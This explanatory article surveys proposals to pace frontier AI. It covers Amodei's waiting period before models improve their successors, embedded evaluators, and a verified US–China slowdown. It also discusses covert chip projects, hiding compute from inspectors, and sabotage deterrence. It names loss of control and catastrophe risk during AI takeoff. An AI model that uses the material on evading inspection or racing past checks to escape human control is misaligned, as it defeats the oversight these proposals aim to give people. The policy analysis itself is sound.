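1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
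3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is the most original part of Amodei's plan. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. METR found in November that AI's help was already making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

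As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Unlike OpenAI's training pauses, the pretraining delay did not follow an accident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

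The delay to dangerous capabilities is probably much shorter than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimates it at two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. If developers kept up a 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

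These estimates assume that the longer wait applies to every improvement, however small. A law that covered only "significantly" better models would give companies an incentive to make many small improvements, each just below the threshold.

Häggström earlier compared Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the lower speed from 50 to 85 and says the driver needs to stop. A 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would add up to only 12 weeks. But a short wait may still be useful practice, because a company has to learn how to keep a new model out of some of its own research before it can do so for longer.

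Lifland disagrees more fundamentally with Amodei about what a domestic law could achieve. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland expects that to take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

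All these rules would depend on evaluators with access inside the companies. They could compare a company's published record of its compute with its actual chip use. During a waiting period, they could check which model wrote which research code. They would also have to judge whether work labelled as safety research was really improving capabilities.

AI could help auditors handle the volume of records. The AI Futures Project points out that auditors could have AI systems inspect private records and then wipe the systems' memories, so that nothing leaks to a rival. It also thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies divide their compute, if the penalties for lying were harsh.

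Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Many would end up applying for jobs at the company if they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them did, but they would not be independent if the industry's own funders paid them well. He expects their relationship with the company to be more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop.

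Karpf was writing in September about evaluators whom Anthropic had invited and could send away. The November proposal would meet part of his objection by legally requiring companies to give evaluators access. Under the framework Anthropic published in June, companies would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. These measures wouldn't address the difference in pay, but the government could charge the companies a fee and use it to pay evaluators competitive salaries.

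### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. The company would face few new costs if the law required everyone to do the testing and auditing it already does, while rivals would have to catch up. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in its way. Anthropic recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days but chose 14 days for itself, which gives some support to his suspicion.

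But Amodei opposes two things that an industry seeking protection would want: a federal law that stops states from passing stricter laws, and a shield against lawsuits over harm caused by companies that comply. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A rule that applies only near the frontier would also spare small companies most of the cost.

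The charge is more convincing against some rules than others. Compulsory audits favour companies that already have auditors. A waiting period restricts the leader most, because it applies only to significantly better models, and a follower could keep using models that match what others already have. A cap on the share of chips used for research falls in between. If every company may use up to 15% of its chips for research, the one with the most chips still does the most research, but it can't extend its lead by shifting more chips from customers to research.

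Rules could also favour whichever companies the government likes. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use risk assessments to punish a company, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A limit on compute shares is harder to abuse in this way because it is the same for everyone and easier to check.

### Existing powers and a new Congress

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. The government might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to restrict the supply of compute. Companies could challenge this in court, since the law's main purpose is to increase production. The group accepts that some of its schemes may need approval from Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits might need it too. The FTC could also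 enforce existing law against AI companies more aggressively, an approach Karpf prefers to letting the industry design its own regulation.

Trump's June executive order did not go as far as Amodei wanted. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei called that month for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By November, he had also called for the speed limit on self-improvement.

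The three bills Amodei endorses in his November essay (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) are meant to restrain China and would not set a pace for American companies. His own proposal is an early outline. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing would involve. Supporters can therefore promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver, and opponents can attack rules nobody has proposed. Leicht still expects the government to try pacing before long, and fears it will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

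The prospects for a law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the publication Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But the new Congress takes over only in January 2027, and Trump has resisted new safety rules. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two thirds of both houses to override him.

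States may act sooner. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws make companies more open but don't limit how fast they develop AI. The AI Futures Project thinks states could enforce some of its pacing schemes. California would be the obvious place to start, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered there.

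## Could the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other?

Inspectors could probably find most of the chips that matter for frontier AI, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has said it wants to slow down. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown, puts the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%. The two countries would have to agree on who keeps the lead, and each would need a believable response if the other cheated.

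### Where the two governments stand

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Such channels can keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but they don't slow AI development in either country.

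Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but China's State Council announced a dialogue on "AI". By the start of October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

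American military policy assumes a race. In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" in a memorandum that mentions "the AI arms race" in passing (Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). Both countries also use export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*).

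China has much less compute than the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but it considers that lead fragile because power grids, permits and local opposition are slowing construction. The gap between the two countries' models is smaller. Anthropic describes Chinese developers as "not far behind", and the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months.

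### Does slowing down hand China the lead?

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads will shape the rules for it, and because the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack other governments. The AI Futures Project thinks China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped.

That is longer than the current lead because followers learn from leaders. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* divides a follower's progress into its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. The second part fades as the gap closes. If it starts out u times as large as the first, and the two countries were moving at the same speed before the leader stopped, then

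catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

With a six-month lead and u = 3.9, catching up takes 12 months, compared with six for a follower that learned nothing from the leader. Gan inferred u from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the formula doesn't show how much Chinese companies actually depend on American ideas. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that a shortage of chips and capital had forced them to find efficient methods of their own. These companies might therefore keep progressing faster than the formula predicts.

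Gan also calculates the chance of a catastrophe in either country when the leader restrains itself and the follower races.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader obeys a ceiling on risk, follower races | 97% |
| Leader waits before using new models for research, follower races | 87% |
| Leader puts 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety, follower races | 41% |
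| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

The ceiling and the waiting period resemble rules that the AI Futures Project and Amodei have proposed for American companies. They backfire in this model because they slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, when its systems are very dangerous and the follower can catch up.

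A joint 12-month pause looks hardly better than a pause by the leader alone. But Gan's low risk figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger in both, perhaps by defending everyone against the other country's AI. If the follower's AI instead stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the chance of catastrophe with a joint 24-month pause rises from 7% to 79%.

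### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as the company's goal in September 2025. China is also trying to build nearly every major part of the chip supply chain at home, according to Chan. Some American strategists believe that China's leaders see the contest as zero-sum and would never accept second place.

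Other evidence suggests that China's ambitions are more ordinary. Chan describes companies working to make their models cheaper to run, and the government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, not for reaching superintelligence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan thinks China's leaders see AI much as the American government does, as an important economic and military technology.

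Most of this evidence fits either view. A country under export controls would want its own chips whatever it planned to do with them, and a country short of chips would need efficient models even if it were racing. The evidence is also little help in predicting what Chinese leaders would do if superintelligence seemed a year away.

### Plan A

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what the project thinks governments should do, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, according to the plan's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

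| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| 2030 | The equipment for checking the agreement is ready |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on capability at the same rate |
| 2035 | Both pause at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

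Each country would regulate its own companies while the other watched. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models, but only in data centres that both countries monitored. Companies would have to publish their training methods and safety research. They would keep customers' conversations and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the models.

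The penalty for cheating is what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, perhaps with off switches it controlled or by attacking sites in third countries. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's homeland. After years of growth, the two countries might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as when they signed. Unless they could destroy the added compute, a collapse of the deal would set off a far faster race than the one they had stopped.

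Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host these targets. The bigger political problem is deciding what each side gives up. According to Astral Codex Ten, China has a reason to accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, answers that Washington is most likely to reject the very terms that make Plan A attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Even Amodei, who wants American companies to slow down, would let them do so only as far as their lead allows.

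Another commenter on the announcement objected that the deal could make ordinary Chinese people rich while weakening Xi and his circle. The commenter who compared China's view of AI with the American government's replied that losing the race to the United States might be worse for those leaders. Given these obstacles, the AI Futures Project's range of 5% to 20% seems reasonable. In 2025, Greenblatt, one of Plan A's authors, gave a strong international agreement a 5% chance. Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

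Other critics think the plan would regulate the wrong thing. In one critic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its models slightly smarter. An American agency with 200 staff spends months asking questions, and by then everyone has copied the method. This critic doubts that regulators could do more than halve the speed of algorithmic progress and would rather destroy the chip factories and their equipment, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had powerful AI.

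The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is also stricter than Plan A. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current AI.

### Checking each other, step by step

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips were doing what their owners said, and that no large group of chips was missing from the declarations. The work has four steps:

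1. **Declare the data centres.** The largest use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so a country could hardly leave one off its list unnoticed. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests exchanging locations before any deal, partly to build the trust that later inspections would need.
2. **Account for the chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Inspectors at the factories would make sure that new chips went only to licensed buyers. Sales records would help them trace older ones.
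3. **Inspect the sites.** Both countries would move their chips to registered data centres. Inspectors from the other country would check that the monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Astral Codex Ten says this equipment would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team expects the first devices to cost less than $10 billion, and later ones to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.
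4. **Check what the chips are doing.** In Larsen and Dean's design for American companies, each company logs every job, with the chip time it used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

If that error means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company allowed to use 15% for capability research could secretly use 21%. By Gan's formula, its research would then go about 18% faster, and a slowdown could still work despite cheating on that scale.

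Better algorithms are harder to check because researchers can find some of them with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) thinks several kinds of AI agreement can be checked but expects severe political resistance to detailed inspection of AI inside weapons. Governments may also disagree about how often inspectors can visit, as they did in the 1963 test-ban talks that Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative*.

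### Could inspectors see 99% of the compute?

Kokotajlo says that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar estimate, that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The plan's analysis of covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and estimates an 80% chance that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating.

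These estimates come from supporters of the plan and assume competent American enforcement. They are also shares of the world's compute, not of China's. If China had 15% of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding about 9% of its own. Astral Codex Ten is therefore wrong to conclude that the United States could be sure of seeing 98.5% of China's chips.

Scattered consumer hardware is a smaller worry. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across multiple sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could use in secret.

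### A hidden project with 1% of the compute

Suppose a hidden project has 1% as much compute as the open projects. To match their pace when they run at full speed, its methods would have to be 100 times as efficient. But during a pause the open projects stop advancing, so the hidden one only has to pass them before inspectors find it.

The table shows the efficiency advantage the hidden project would need to do what the open projects could do in one year at full speed. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the advantage is 1/(0.01 × T²), where T is the number of years the hidden project takes. The last column assumes instead that speed rises in proportion to compute.

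| Time the hidden project takes | Advantage needed, Gan's assumption | Advantage needed, speed proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 times | 100 times |
| 2 years | 25 times | 50 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 20 times |
| 10 years | None | 10 times |

In Plan A's scenario, the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 high-end chips, or 0.5% of the roughly 100 million that the open projects have for research. Under Gan's assumption, the hidden project would need about 14 years to do a year's work with ordinary methods. This is similar to the scenario's own estimate, in which a hidden project that starts in 2030 reaches the level of top human experts in about 2043.

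The claim that a covert project could not keep up therefore holds if the project has few chips, cannot get many more, and makes no great secret discovery. If a project began with 1% and smuggling doubled its stock every year, it would finish the year's work in about 4.3 years instead of ten. By then it would have about 20 times as many chips and be much harder to hide. With no new supply, its stock would shrink as chips wore out. Watching the factories may therefore matter more than finding every old chip.

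### Smuggling, better algorithms and open weights

American investigators say Chinese firms already obtain restricted chips through shell companies and smuggling networks. Inspectors in chip factories could stop much of this, but they could not easily trace chips that disappeared years earlier. This is a good reason to start tracking chips now, as *The Closing Window* recommends.

A secret discovery is harder to rule out. By one common estimate, a human brain does about as much computation as a single high-end chip, which suggests that far more efficient methods than today's are possible. But a small secret team wouldn't necessarily find them first. If the whole field made its methods three times as efficient every year, a 100-fold advantage would equal just over four years of the field's progress.

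Plan A would make a hidden project's work easier in one way, because the project could read everything the open projects published. To limit this advantage, companies would improve their models mainly by adding chips, while regulators held back better algorithms. Publication should also weaken the incentive to look for new methods, as it does in Gan's model of competing companies. Romeo Dean, another of the plan's authors, has accepted that holding back algorithms would depend mostly on regulation.

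Some critics would let only approved scientists see the research. But Chinese and American officials would then both know about any breakthrough that inspectors found, and either government could use it in secret. Publishing the research is also risky, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous idea once it is public.

Open-weight models create a similar problem because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. The best ones trail the best closed models by about four months. A hidden project could start from one of these, and a newly published method might make old models more dangerous. An agreement would have to stop companies from releasing weights near the capability limit. This restriction would most affect Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models. China's draft export rules would instead simplify licences for open-source exports.

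### How long would a deal last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks when two rivals would keep a pause voluntarily. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly restarts gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival responds in time, the race resumes and both get 1.0.

Suppose a country expects its rival to catch it cheating with probability p. Cheating is then worth p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 on average, which is less than the 2.5 from complying if p is above about 32%. A modest chance of being caught can therefore deter cheating, although at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about 68% of the time.

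Keeping that chance at 32% gets harder as the pause goes on, because compute keeps growing. A cheater then needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so inspectors have less time to catch it. The table shows this for a follower that starts six months behind.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the deal after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
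| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The deal stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when its value falls below that of racing, which is 1.0. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the deal from starting. If the deal also committed both countries to equal safety research, it would last until month 25.5. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

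Plan A's pause lasts five years and lets other countries catch up, which leaves less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no deal would be possible at the ordinary cost of monitoring. But the model assumes that a cheater restarts its whole national programme. Under Plan A, inspectors should notice that quickly, and only a much smaller and slower project could stay hidden. The model is therefore a weaker argument against Plan A than against a pause that has weak inspections, or one that lets compute grow with no way to switch it off.

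A country caught cheating may still go unpunished. Gan's penalty for cheating is to resume the race, but if racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower advance than race against it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have lowered that risk.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country could instead threaten to wreck its rival's project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed this approach and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to dominate the world by building far more powerful AI than anyone else, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, striking its data centres. The three argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

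Sabotage requires no treaty and little trust, and it punishes a cheater without restarting the race. With a harsher penalty, inspectors also don't have to catch as many cheaters. If a country caught cheating in Gan's game received a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would deter it from cheating.

However, a government has to know when to strike. Companies can use their best models internally for months, so a rival that relied on spies might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In Gan's main example, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of takeoff, which leaves little time to confirm that a project is dangerous. Bombing a data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers, and a state that thought its rival would never risk that would ignore the threat. An attack would destroy chips but not what researchers have learned. The threat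 also doesn't make anyone's AI safer, because states could keep racing up to whatever point they thought would provoke an attack.

A treaty can set that point openly and give both countries time for safety research, but each government must let its rival's inspectors into places that may hold military and commercial secrets. Gan includes the cost of monitoring but leaves out this loss of security, which some scholars think is why arms control is so rare. Negotiations can also take years, and either government can withdraw.

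Plan A combines the two approaches. Each country learns from inspections when to act, and it can destroy data centres in third countries with less risk of war. This is safer than sabotage guided only by spies, but a false alarm, or a hacker who took over the off switches, could destroy much of the world's compute and end the agreement.

### What could start before a deal

The two governments could start with the September dialogue. IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of checking them. Either country can also do safety research without an agreement, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this research could make every country's practices safer.

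Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. If Chinese companies depend on American advances as much as he believes, the American rules would slow them too. American voters might support such rules. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

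Governments will probably become more willing to act as AI disrupts more of ordinary life, but by then a hidden project would start with more capable models and have less work left to do. In Plan A's scenario, the deal begins in 2029, about a year before AI can automate the engineering behind AI. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, before that deal would begin.
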